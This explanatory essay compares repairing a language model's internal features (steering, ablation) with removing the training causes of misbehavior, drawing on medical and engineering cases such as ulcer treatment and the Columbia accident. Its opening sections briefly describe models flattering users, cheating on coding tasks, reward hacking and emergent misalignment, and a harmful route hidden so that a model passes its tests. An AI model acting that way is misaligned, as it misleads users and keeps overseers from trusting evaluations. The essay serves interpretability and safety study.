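# Internal Mechanisms and Training Causes of AI Misbehavior: When Editing a Feature Fixes the Root Cause

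## Two answers to why a model misbehaved

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. Their behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer, and some of it is unwanted. For example, a model may flatter its users, cheat on a programming task or give dangerous advice.

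An investigator can look for the cause of a model's misbehavior in the finished model or in its training history. Inside the finished model, some process produces the bad text each time the program runs. Something in training put that process there, such as a batch of bad examples or a scoring rule that favored the wrong answers. Engineers can often alter the internal process directly, without training the model again. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the prohibitive cost of retraining as a reason direct edits are so valuable for large language models. But a direct edit may hide the fault without repairing it, and the difference is hard to see from outside because the bad outputs stop in both cases.

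### How training makes a model

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, usually in three stages.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage. Engineers feed the network an enormous body of text, split into words and parts of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every piece that could come next. The training procedure then computes a loss, a number that is high when the network gave the actual next piece a low probability. For every weight, it works out whether a slight increase or decrease would have lowered the loss, and it moves the weight a little in that direction. After very many such steps, the network can continue almost any kind of text. That includes text nobody would want from an assistant, because the loss measures only how accurately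 the network predicts the next piece.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. A company might fine-tune its pre-trained model on sample conversations in which an assistant answers well, and a customer might then fine-tune the result on its own documents. A small set can have wide effects. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, leads to many other kinds of harmful behavior.

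In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers. Human raters, a second model that imitates the raters, or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests, then gives each answer a score. This score is the reward signal, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Nobody shows the model a correct answer at this stage. If the model happens to find a way to score highly that the designers did not intend, training reinforces that too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

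### Finding a feature and changing it

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but the model's intermediate results, called activations, change with each input. For each piece of text, the model computes a list of activations at each layer, often several thousand numbers long. This list is also a point in a space with that many dimensions. Some directions in that space, called features, track things a person can recognize, such as a language, a tone, or a character trait. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is the feature's direction, scaled to length one, then the dot product *h·v* measures how strongly the feature is present.

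Researchers find features in two main ways. When they already know which trait they want, such as flattery, they can collect flattering and candid answers to the same questions, run the model on both sets, average the activations for each, and subtract the candid average from the flattering one. The result is a direction that points from candor toward flattery. When they don't know what to look for, they can train a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to represent something fairly specific. A researcher then reads the texts on which a direction is most active and names it, though the name is an interpretation and may be wrong.

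Either method shows only that the feature is strong when the model flatters, which is a correlation. To test whether the feature contributes to the flattery, researchers change it and observe the output. In steering, they add the direction to the activations while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h* + *αv*, where a positive *α* strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. In ablation, they remove the direction by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v*. They can also ablate the direction in the weights, by changing every weight matrix that writes to the activations so that its output has no component along *v*. An intervention on the activations lasts only while someone keeps applying it and leaves the stored model unchanged. Ablating in the weights changes the stored model, so every copy includes the edit, although later training can change those weights again.

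This work aims at what philosophers of science call a mechanistic explanation. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), such an explanation identifies the parts of a mechanism, how they interact and how their organization produces the phenomenon, and researchers learn what each part contributes by altering the parts piecemeal.

### From training to output, by two routes

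The process inside the finished model that produces the bad output when it runs is the proximal mechanism. The data, reward signal or training process that gave the model this mechanism is the upstream cause. If training changes a behavior by changing a feature, so that altering the feature alters the behavior, then the feature is a mediating feature, and the three stand in a chain:

training → feature → bad output

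In practice, a second arrow nearly always runs directly from training to the bad output. It represents everything else training changed that contributes to the fault, whether other features or tendencies spread so thinly across the weights that nobody has isolated them.

In an invented example, a company fine-tunes a model on a new batch of customer-service transcripts, and its rate of bad answers on a set of test questions rises from 2% to 30%. Researchers find a feature that is unusually strong in the bad answers. When they ablate it, the rate falls to 12%. Ablation removes 18 of the 28 percentage points that training added, so about 64% of the increase passes through the feature. The other 10 points reach the output by some other route.

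The same thing in symbols: let *X* be 1 if the model went through the fine-tuning and 0 if it did not, let *Z* be the strength of the feature and let *Y* be the percentage of bad answers. Then

*Z* = *bX*

*Y* = 2 + *aX* + *cZ*

so that the total effect of the training is *a* + *bc*. Here *a*, the route around the feature, is 10, and *bc*, the route through it, is 18.

That share depends on several assumptions. One, built into the equations, is that the two routes are independent, which may not be true. Suppose the researchers add the feature to the model from before fine-tuning, at the strength it later acquired, and the rate rises only from 2% to 9%. The feature by itself then accounts for 7 of the 28 points, or 25%. Both figures are correct, because the feature has a larger effect in combination with the other changes than it does alone, so the share depends on the model in which it is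 measured.

A backup mechanism can also distort the figure. James Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a group of genes that produces a trait while a second group is inactive. If the active group is disabled, the second group switches on and produces the trait instead. A geneticist who tried only that experiment would wrongly conclude that the first group had no part in producing the trait. The right test is to keep the second group inactive and then vary the first. A language model may also contain backups, in which case ablating one feature makes it look less important than it is.

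The same entry discusses two routes that cancel, where *a* = −*bc*. In a language model, this would happen if training strengthened a harmful feature and also strengthened, elsewhere in the network, a tendency to refuse that exactly offset it. The rate of bad answers would not change, and the model would pass its tests. But the harmful route would still be there, and anything that weakened only the refusals could let the bad answers through.

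Even if none of these complications applies and 64% is exactly right, the figure doesn't show whether the fault would come back if the company trained the model again. Suppose two teams each train a copy of the ablated model, both starting at 12%. The first team still has the transcripts in its training data. Each further step on them pushes the weights toward the same bad answers, and training may rebuild the old direction or strengthen another with the same effect, until the rate is back near 30%. The second team has replaced the transcripts with sound ones, so that push is gone and the rate may well stay at 12% or fall. The results could differ in this way even if the share were 100%, because the researchers measured it with the weights frozen. Ablation holds the feature at zero but doesn't change the training data that produced it.

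Conversely, deleting the transcripts from the company's disks does not change the finished model. Its weights already reflect training on them, and the rate stays at 30% until someone edits the model or trains it further.

### The same distinction in biology

Biologists have long argued about a similar pair of answers. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, Ernst Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started to fly south on the night of August 25. He gave four answers and considered all of them legitimate. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to certain signals. The days had grown short enough to make it ready to migrate. And a mass of cold air came through that day. Mayr called the day length and the cold, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes of the migration.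 He called the winter shortage of food and the inherited disposition ultimate causes, because they have a history and natural selection had built them into the bird over thousands of generations. "Ultimate" here does not mean "more real". Mayr held that a full understanding needs both kinds of cause, and that many heated arguments about causes would never have started if the two sides had noticed that they were answering different questions.

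One of his illustrations resembles steering. Earlier writers had explained a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. An experimenter then showed that feeding tadpoles thyroid gland can make them grow legs at any age, even when they are too young to live on land. The experiment shows what triggers leg growth, but not why frogs have a mechanism that responds to thyroid in that way. Similarly, a researcher who adds a flattery feature and gets flattery still has to find out where the feature came from.

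Mayr also put the distinction in terms of information theory. He wrote that the functional biologist studies how an organism decodes the program in its DNA, while the evolutionary biologist studies how the program came to be what it is. In a language model, the weights take the place of the DNA. The comparison is imperfect because Mayr's ultimate causes act on a species over many generations, while training acts on one model. In that respect training is more like the development of an individual, which Mayr classed as proximate.

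In 1963 the animal behavior researcher Niko Tinbergen offered a finer division. He asked what mechanism triggers a behavior, how it develops over the animal's lifetime, how it evolved and what it is good for. *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) applies all four questions to machines. Mechanism covers the immediate causes of a behavior, such as how a poker program represents the state of the game or evaluates possible continuations. Development covers how the machine acquired the behavior, whether from its designers' choices, its training data or its own experience. The paper's example of experience is a reinforcement learning agent that picks up peculiar short-term trading strategies from the market's response to its own past trades. The other two questions concern the wider setting. For example, an algorithm that maximizes engagement may spread because the social media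 sites that use it outlast those that don't. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts the four questions to research on the insides of neural networks, and it also lists training data under development, separate from the internal mechanism.

In Tinbergen's terms, the proximal mechanism is the answer to the question about mechanism, and the upstream cause is the answer to the one about development. Tinbergen's scheme fits better than Mayr's pair and also leaves room for earlier causes, such as the commercial pressure that made a company choose a certain reward signal.

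Laland, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) criticize Mayr's division for a different reason in *Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited*. They agree with him that people often treat the two kinds of answer as rivals when they are not, but they object that he made causation run one way. That works for the warbler, since a bird's migration has no effect on the seasons, but not for the peacock, whose tail evolves in response to peahens' preferences while those preferences evolve in response to the tail. Similarly, earthworms change the soil they live in, and the changed soil then shapes their evolution.

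The objection matters for language models because the stages of training differ in whether what the model learns affects its later training. Pre-training on a fixed body of text resembles the warbler's case, since the text stays the same whatever the model learns from it. Reinforcement learning is closer to the peacock's. It scores the model's own answers, so a feature that makes a certain trick more common also creates more chances for the trick to be rewarded, and the reward strengthens the feature. Editing the feature during such training therefore changes the answers that are scored, and it becomes hard to distinguish treating the mechanism from treating its cause.

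### Causes as things one can change

On the manipulability view of causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry surveys and Woodward has done much to develop, *C* is a cause of *E* if changing *C* in the right way would change *E*. More than one thing can pass this test, so asking which of the two is *the* cause of the bad answers is a poor question. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing its needle down can't bring on a storm, because air pressure drives both. Similarly, a feature can be strong whenever the model misbehaves without influencing what the model does, which is why researchers who find a feature go on to steer or ablate it.

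To change something "in the right way", the change must be surgical, meaning that it affects the outcome only through the thing changed. If patients recover because they were given a pill, and would have recovered on a sugar pill too, the drug did not cure them. Ablation can mislead in a similar way. If an experimenter removes a large enough part of a model's activations, the model will stop giving harmful advice because it can no longer write sensible sentences. A careful experimenter therefore also removes a random direction, to see how much of the drop in harmful advice comes from general damage.

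Critics have long complained that the view is circular, since manipulating something already means causing it to change. Woodward partly accepts this and gives up on defining causation in non-causal terms. He argues that the account is still informative because it spells out what different causal claims imply about different experiments. This concession matters little to someone trying to repair a model.

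By this standard, the feature in the invented example is a cause, because ablating it lowers the rate from 30% to 12%. The transcripts are also a cause, because a model trained without them would have stayed at 2%. A gap in the training data can be a cause too. On this view, a gardener's failure to water a plant is a cause of its death, and a company's failure to include any examples of a certain situation can likewise be a cause of what its model does there. Zhang and colleagues say that largely separate communities study the two kinds of cause. One attributes outputs to internal components of the finished model, and the other does data attribution, which estimates which training examples led to a behavior. Zhang and colleagues argue that neither approach is sufficient alone, and they leave the question of how patterns in training data become encoded in a model's neurons to future research.

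If both are causes, we need a way to choose between them other than asking which is the "real" one. *Causation in Biology* (Woodward, 2009) describes ways causal relationships differ, and two of them, stability and specificity, bear directly on repairs. Stability is whether a relationship still holds when background conditions change. Ablation lowers the rate of bad answers on the company's test questions, but it may not do so in long conversations or after another month of training. Specificity is partly how close a relationship comes to one cause having one effect, so a feature that affects only flattery is a better target for editing than one that also affects politeness.

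### Five questions for a proposed fix

A root-cause fix stops the model from producing a fault, rather than blocking the fault after the model produces it. People disagree about which changes qualify, and where a change is made does not settle the dispute. The following five questions apply to edited features and cleaned data sets, and also to medicines and machine repairs.

1. Is the upstream cause still at work? Bad data that shaped a model once and will never enter its training again is a different matter from a reward signal that goes on scoring its answers every week. In the second situation an edit to the feature has to hold against a steady push.

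2. Does the fault have routes around the feature? In the invented example they carry 10 of the 28 points. A low rate after ablation is good evidence that little gets past, provided that the researchers have also looked for reserves.

3. Does the fix last under further training? This is its durability. Companies rarely leave a model alone after they repair it, and even harmless new training moves the weights. The only way to find out is to train the repaired model further and measure again.

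4. Does it hold in new situations? This is Woodward's stability applied to inputs. A fix that researchers developed on one set of questions may have removed the fault on questions of that sort and left it in place on others.

5. What else does it damage? Features overlap, and a direction that tracks a bad trait may also carry something useful. Retraining has side effects of its own, since a model that loses a body of data also loses whatever was worth learning from it.

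## Stomach ulcers: suppressing acid and curing the infection

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. Stomach acid eats into the lining, so for most of the twentieth century doctors treated ulcers by reducing the acid. The ulcers healed but very often came back. In the 1980s, two Australian doctors traced most ulcers to a bacterial infection, which the acid treatments had left in place. In the terms used for models, the infection is the upstream cause and the acid is a mediator.

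### Treating the acid

In 1910 Karl Schwarz coined the rule "no acid, no ulcer", and the surgeon Lester Dragstedt later demonstrated that high acidity could produce ulcers by itself. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease and its relevance for network epistemology* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) recounts both episodes. Dragstedt raised the suspected cause and the fault appeared, which is the kind of evidence researchers now gather by steering a model. Acid is a cause of ulcers, and later discoveries did not overturn that.

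Surgeons lowered stomach acid by cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, or by removing part of the stomach. The results were often good, but *Inhibiting the proton pump*, a review of acid-blocking drugs, lists serious side effects, including new ulcers and a risk of cancer in what remained of the stomach. From the 1970s doctors also had effective drugs. Ranitidine blocks one of the signals that trigger acid production, and the later proton pump inhibitors, such as omeprazole, shut down the pump that secretes the acid.

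*The Care of Peptic Ulcer Patients* reports on 178 people whom doctors contacted 5 to 12 years after medical treatment for a stomach ulcer. Only 42 had had no recurrence, and 57 had relapsed badly enough to need part of the stomach removed. The physician who reported these figures concluded that bed rest already healed ulcers, but that medicine lacked a way to stop them from returning.

The partial success of acid treatment may also have delayed the discovery of the infection. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Acid came up in 145 of them, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. They attribute this neglect of bacteria partly to the success of nerve-cutting, and also to early bacterial findings that nobody could reproduce and a fashion for blaming stress. If repairing the mediator works well enough, people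 have less reason to look for an earlier cause.

### The infection and the trials

Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, noticed small curved bacteria in the lower stomach of about half the patients whose tissue samples he examined, always close to inflamed lining. He and a colleague, Barry Marshall, then studied samples from 100 patients, and Marshall grew the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*. They found it in almost all the patients who had an inflamed stomach or an ulcer. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), which announced their prize, attributes more than 90% of duodenal ulcers and up to 80% of stomach ulcers to the infection.

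It also describes how the infection is thought to work. People usually catch the bacterium in early childhood and may carry it for life. Inflammation in the lower stomach causes the uninfected upper part to make more acid, which can damage the duodenum. The infection probably causes ulcers in other ways too. *Is Helicobacter pylori Infection the Primary Cause of Duodenal Ulceration* points out that acid-suppressing drugs don't treat the infection or the inflammation, so the lining remains abnormal and vulnerable once the patient stops taking them.

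To show that the infection was a cause of ulcers, researchers had to remove it without changing anything else. Early treatments contained bismuth, which kills the bacterium but might also protect the stomach lining directly, so it was unclear which effect explained a drop in ulcers. A drop in harmful answers after an ablation is ambiguous in the same way if the ablation also damages the rest of the model.

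*Effect of ranitidine and amoxicillin plus metronidazole on the eradication of Helicobacter pylori* (1993) describes a trial that avoided this problem. All 104 patients had the infection and a history of recurring duodenal ulcers, and took ranitidine every night for six or ten weeks. For 12 days, half also took two antibiotics, neither of which acts directly on the lining, while the other half took identical-looking placebos. The antibiotics cleared the infection in 46 of 52 patients, while it disappeared in only 1 of the 52 on placebo.

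After six weeks, the ulcers had healed in 92% of the antibiotic group and 75% of the placebo group, a useful but modest advantage. Among the patients whom the investigators could follow for 12 months after healing, ulcers came back in 4 of 50 (8%) in the antibiotic group and 42 of 49 (86%) in the placebo group.

An earlier trial gave a similar result. *Effect of treatment of Helicobacter pylori infection on the long-term recurrence* (1992) followed 109 infected patients with newly healed ulcers for up to two years. Some had taken only ranitidine, and the others had also taken bismuth and two antibiotics for two weeks. For duodenal ulcers, the estimated probability of recurrence was 95% after ranitidine alone and 12% after the combination. Half the patients who had taken only ranitidine relapsed within 12 weeks of healing.

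These figures differ so much partly because the comparison groups stopped taking ranitidine once their ulcers had healed. The trials therefore provide little evidence about continued acid suppression. MDedge, a publication for physicians, gives a recurrence rate of about 10% for patients who stay on acid-suppressing drugs. That is close to the 8% and 12% after antibiotics, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different patients. The clear advantage of antibiotics was that patients could stop treatment and stay well.

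Treatment changed quickly. *Modified Omeprazole-Based Triple Therapy* (1998) reports that in 1994 a US National Institutes of Health conference recommended antimicrobial drugs for ulcer patients, whether the ulcer was their first or a recurrence. According to *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years*, planned ulcer operations had almost ended by the early 1990s.

### Ulcers from painkillers

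According to the same review, emergency ulcer surgery in rich countries is now largely for perforations due to overuse of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), common painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen. These drugs cause ulcers by reducing the body's production of substances that protect the stomach lining, so that even ordinary amounts of acid can injure it.

In long-term users of these painkillers, clearing the infection helped very little. Hawkey, Tulassay and colleagues (1998), in *Randomised controlled trial of Helicobacter pylori eradication in patients on non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, studied 285 patients with ulcers, past ulcers or indigestion who kept taking NSAIDs. All received omeprazole at first, and half also received antibiotics. Six months later, the estimated probability of being free of ulcers was 56% with antibiotics and 53% without, a difference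 that chance could easily explain. The antibiotics had not cleared every infection, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, because patients who no longer had the bacterium at the end of the trial did no better than those who still had it. Existing stomach ulcers healed less well in the antibiotic group.

Suppressing acid did help prevent ulcers from returning. In *Lansoprazole reduces ulcer relapse after eradication of Helicobacter pylori in nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug users*, doctors first cleared the infection and healed the ulcers, then put 43 patients on naproxen. Within eight weeks, ulcers returned in one of the 22 patients who also took lansoprazole, a proton pump inhibitor, and in nine of the 21 who took naproxen alone. The trial was small, but the difference between 4.5% and 42.9% is unlikely to be due to chance.

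The two causes are partly connected. MJA's *In other journals* (2002) summarizes a Hong Kong trial of 100 infected patients who were about to take NSAIDs for the first time. Treating the infection first reduced their risk of ulcers. So the infection seems to matter for people starting these painkillers, while treating it in established users with stomach trouble seems to come too late or change too little.

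Stopping the painkiller would fix the root cause, but someone with severe arthritis may be unwilling to stop because the drug that harms the stomach also makes walking bearable. Developers can face the same difficulty when the same training data gives a model both a fault and something they want to keep.

Neither treatment does better on all five questions. Antibiotics do far better on durability, because an untreated infection keeps acting for life and ulcers soon return when acid suppression ends. MDedge puts reinfection at about 1% a year, though it is higher where the bacterium is common. Acid suppression does better in a new situation, because it still works when a painkiller causes the ulcer and antibiotics mostly don't. Some ulcers recur even during acid suppression, so either the suppression is incomplete or ulcers can form in other ways. Antibiotics can also do other damage. In the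 1993 trial, 15% of the patients who took them had side effects, mainly diarrhea, and the Nobel Assembly warned that giving them to every healthy carrier would breed resistant bacteria.

### A fault that stays and a harm that doesn't happen

Doctors cannot yet routinely remove the root cause of phenylketonuria, a rare inherited disease. People with the disease have faulty copies of the gene for an enzyme that breaks down phenylalanine, a component of nearly all dietary protein, so phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the growing brain. Without treatment, most affected children develop severe intellectual disability.

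Many countries test newborns for the disease. Babies who start a diet very low in phenylalanine within their first weeks generally develop normally, although every cell in their bodies still carries the faulty gene. The diet keeps phenylalanine low, which prevents the damage rather than repairing it afterward, so in that respect it does much more than treat symptoms.

But the diet works only while the patient keeps to it. Doctors used to let many patients return to ordinary food in later childhood, when the most dangerous period for the brain seemed to be over. They now generally advise staying on the diet for life, partly because high phenylalanine in a pregnant woman's blood can injure a fetus that has not inherited the disease. This can happen even if she has felt well for years without the diet.

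### Suppressing the wrong thing

Acid and phenylalanine are good targets because they help cause the harm. Treating something that only accompanies a harm can be useless or make things worse. Some people who survive a heart attack have frequent extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and they are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress these beats, so it was reasonable to hope that they would also prevent deaths, and researchers set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to test this.

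*Preliminary report* (1989) describes a study that began by giving each patient one or more of three drugs and recording their heartbeat. Of 2,309 patients, 1,727 had their extra beats suppressed, and only these went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or receive a placebo. The trial therefore compared survival only among patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed.

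After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos (3.0%). The investigators stopped this part of the trial early. Journal Watch (1991) reported a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should no longer use treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

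Markers and mediators both help predict an outcome, but changing a mediator affects the outcome, while changing a marker does not. The extra beats may be only a marker. A badly scarred heart could cause both the beats and the sudden deaths, in which case suppressing the beats would leave the scar and the risk of sudden death unchanged.

The trial doesn't settle this, however, because each drug did more than suppress beats. Suppose suppression prevented *m* deaths per 100 patients while the drugs caused *n* deaths in other ways. The early results show only that

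*n* − *m* = 7.7 − 3.0 = 4.7

If the beats are only a marker, *m* is 0 and the drugs killed 4.7 patients in every 100. But *m* could also be 2 and *n* 6.7, in which case the beats would be a real mediator and the drugs a harmful way to treat them. The drugs made patients worse off either way. To find out which is true, researchers would have to suppress the beats without the drugs' other effects.

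An engineer can make the same mistake with a model by measuring success by the strength of a feature. If a feature is strong whenever the model gives dangerous advice, and an edit cuts the feature by 90%, the edit's success still depends on how often the model gives dangerous advice afterwards, including in the rare and serious cases that a short test may miss.

### What regulators ask of a drug

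Drug regulators have had to write such distinctions into rules, as they have for Alzheimer's disease. A symptomatic treatment improves a patient's memory or daily functioning without slowing the damage in the brain. A disease-modifying treatment slows or stops that damage. A curative treatment would end the disease, so the patient would no longer need treatment.

In its *Guideline on the clinical investigation of medicines for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease* (2018), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) sets two conditions for disease modification. Symptoms must progress more slowly or stop progressing, and there must be evidence of a delay in the underlying disease process. The agency concedes that the second condition is hard to meet without well-tested biological measurements, so it may accept a slower clinical decline, shown by a suitable trial design, as an alternative goal.

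Such designs look at what happens when treatment stops or starts late. Suppose that after a year patients on a new drug score five points higher on a memory test than patients on placebo. If everyone then stops treatment and the gap soon closes, the drug was probably only masking symptoms. If the gap remains, the drug has probably slowed the disease, even though both groups go on declining. In the delayed-start design, the subject of Guizzaro's *Delayed start design in neurodegenerative diseases*, the placebo group starts the drug partway through, so no one has to stop taking it. If the late starters catch up, the extra months of treatment gave the early starters no lasting benefit.

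The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach in its draft guidance, *Early Alzheimer's Disease* (2024). For a drug that targets the disease process, the FDA looks for a change in the long-term course of patients' cognition and would generally expect equally persuasive effects on the biology. A drug for symptoms usually has to improve how well patients function as well as their scores on a word-recall test.

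The FDA sometimes accepts a biological measurement as a stand-in for benefit. It has given accelerated approval to antibodies that clear amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the brains of Alzheimer's patients, because it judged that a reduction in amyloid was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. But it has required further trials to confirm the benefit, and it warns that a stand-in suitable for one drug may not suit another.

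Neither agency requires the maker of a disease-modifying drug to know what starts the disease. Scientists still disagree about what starts Alzheimer's, and the EMA guideline describes the amyloid theory as central to drug development but not the only theory. A cure must meet a much higher standard. RAPS (2025) reported that, according to the EMA, no treatment had been shown to stop symptoms from progressing.

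An ulcer drug that only suppresses acid would do badly in a withdrawal test, and so would steering, since the fault can return as soon as someone switches the steering off. Ablation in the weights is more like cutting the vagus nerve to reduce acid, because there is no ongoing treatment to stop. The closest equivalent to a withdrawal test is to train the edited model further and see whether the fault returns.

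### Is control enough?

The ulcer trials are the best argument for the view that only removing the origin of a disease cures it. Acid treatments had improved for decades, but patients still depended on tablets or surgery, and the Nobel Assembly says that they could be cured only when the bacteria were gone. A treatment that controls a mediator, such as acid, has to continue for as long as the underlying cause remains, and one lapse may be enough for a relapse.

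The opposing view is that lasting control of the mediator is all a patient needs. A child with phenylketonuria who grows up healthy needs no deeper repair, and an arthritis patient on a proton pump inhibitor may never have another ulcer. Defenders of this view can also question why the infection should count as the origin. Only 10 to 15% of infected people ever get an ulcer, so other factors must contribute, such as the patient's genes and the strain of the bacterium. The infection also has earlier causes, often including transmission from mother to child.

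The infection is still worth singling out, because it is the only thing on that list that a short treatment can remove and whose removal usually lets the patient stop treatment. This reason is practical and doesn't apply to every disease. Lifelong tablets make little sense for someone whose infection will clear in two weeks. But for someone who can't change a gene or give up a painkiller, controlling the disease is the best treatment available, and whether that is enough depends on how reliably it can continue.

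### Where models differ from patients

The infection is the weakest part of the comparison with models. *Helicobacter pylori* keeps inflaming the stomach while it lives there, but bad training data do nothing further to a model once training ends. The stomach lining also heals by itself after antibiotics kill the bacteria, whereas a neural network has no comparable tendency to recover. The comparison holds best while the data or reward signal that caused the fault is still training the model. A finished model is closer to a patient with phenylketonuria, who carries the genetic fault permanently, although engineers can change weights far more easily than doctors can change genes.

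Doctors can also measure stomach acid, whereas researchers may have misread what a feature represents. But engineers can run experiments that doctors can't. They can make two exact copies of a model, treat one and leave the other alone, then train both for another month and compare them. If the treatment does harm, they still have the original model.

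## The Columbia accident: the foam, the organization and the dispute over root causes

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on February 1, 2003, sixteen minutes before its scheduled landing, killing all seven astronauts. An independent 13-member board investigated for nearly seven months. It traced the physical cause to a piece of foam insulation and gave equal weight to how NASA, the US space agency, had managed the shuttle. NASA then redesigned the part of the fuel tank that had shed the foam. On the next flight, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank.

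### From the foam to the break-up

At launch, the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, was attached to the side of a large external tank of liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen. The hydrogen was at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. Foam on the tank kept the propellants from boiling and kept ice from forming on the outside, where it could break off and hit the orbiter. Machines sprayed most of the foam, but workers shaped some parts by hand, including the bipod ramps, two foam wedges over the fittings that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter.

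The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the physical failure to a piece of foam that came off the left bipod ramp 81.7 seconds after launch. The foam struck the front edge of the left wing, near the lower half of the eighth of 22 hard carbon panels that shielded the wing's aluminum structure from the heat of re-entry. Columbia spent 16 days in space with the damage. On its return, superheated air entered through the breach and gradually melted the aluminum, until the weakened wing failed and the orbiter broke apart.

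In July 2003, engineers tested whether foam could do this much damage by firing a 1.67-pound block of it at a wing panel at 777 feet per second. The block left a hole about 16 inches across.

Why the foam came off is less certain, and the Board thought the precise reasons might never be known. Investigators cut open three other bipod ramps and found hidden defects, so the ramp on Columbia's tank probably had some too. But no single factor they analyzed could explain the loss. NASA's usual explanation was that gas trapped in small voids expanded during the climb and popped the foam off. Douglas Osheroff, a physicist on the Board, tested part of this idea by gluing foam to a brass plate and forcing dyed liquid into it from below. He expected an explosion, but at about 45 pounds per square inch the liquid leaked out through a thin crack that ran straight up to the surface. The pressure inside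 the crack pushed sideways, so it could not throw the foam off. Osheroff concluded that pressure could shed foam only where it acted across a wide flaw roughly parallel to the surface.

This result mattered because NASA had already based repairs on the trapped-gas explanation. After a ramp lost foam in 1990, engineers poked vent holes in the nearby foam to let the gas escape.

### How NASA came to accept the losses

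The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the orbiter, so the designers of the wing's front edge did not require it to withstand debris. The tank shed such debris on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, and technicians had to replace more than 300 of the tiles that protected the orbiter from heat. The Board found foam loss on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. The left bipod ramp lost foam on 7 (about 10%) of the 72 flights where cameras showed it well enough to tell.

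NASA's procedures required engineers to resolve a problem like this, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. After the first known loss of ramp foam, in 1983, managers closed the matter because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles. The paperwork did not mention any fix for the shedding. In 1992, after another ramp loss, one NASA office called the damage an "accepted flight risk" while another said it was not a safety issue.

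A worse strike in 1988 knocked a tile off the orbiter Atlantis. The bare spot happened to lie over a thick aluminum plate, which may have kept the heat from burning through. NASA traced the debris to the nose cap of a booster rocket and adopted an improved coating there. In 1997, Columbia returned with 308 marks, and engineers found that the tank's foam had started flaking earlier in the climb than usual. They traced the change to a new foaming gas, which NASA had adopted to reduce its use of ozone-damaging chemicals. Over the next nine flights, they thinned the foam in the affected area and added vent holes, then closed the issue because shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board objected that this was only the level of earlier years. The repair had addressed what made the shedding worse, but not the older problem.

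The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this pattern the normalization of deviance. People see something the design forbids, nothing terrible happens, and the next occurrence seems more normal. Each safe landing made foam loss look less dangerous, although the foam and the wing were no safer.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the left bipod ramp gouged the insulation on a booster. Managers asked engineers to find the root cause, but the deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight. At the next launch review, the tank's managers argued that more than 100 tanks had flown and that the ramp's design had not changed, though it had. A safety office also estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would lose no foam from that area.

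The size of that error becomes clearer over several flights. NASA was trying to fly ten missions in less than 16 months, to complete a core stage of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004. If the chance of a ramp loss is *p* on each flight and flights are independent, then the chance of at least one loss in ten flights is

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

The answer is about 10% using the safety office's 1% and about 65% using the Board's 10%. Headquarters had sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the deadline.

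Engineers saw the foam strike in launch pictures the day after Columbia took off. Managers decided against having the crew inspect the wing or requesting images of it in orbit. The Board judged that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. The organizational causes it listed include years of tight budgets, pressure to keep to schedule, barriers that stopped safety information from reaching decision-makers, and a habit of treating past success as proof of safety.

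### The repair and the next flight

According to the Board's *Executive Summary*, the recommendations that NASA had to carry out before flying again were largely physical. They were to prevent foam loss, film launches better, and give crews a way to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit. Most of the recommendations about the organization concerned what NASA would need to keep flying safely in later years.

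NASA eliminated the bipod ramps and left the metal fittings bare. To prevent ice, it put four electric heaters below each fitting (NASA, 2016). The repair was durable because the ramps were no longer there to shed foam.

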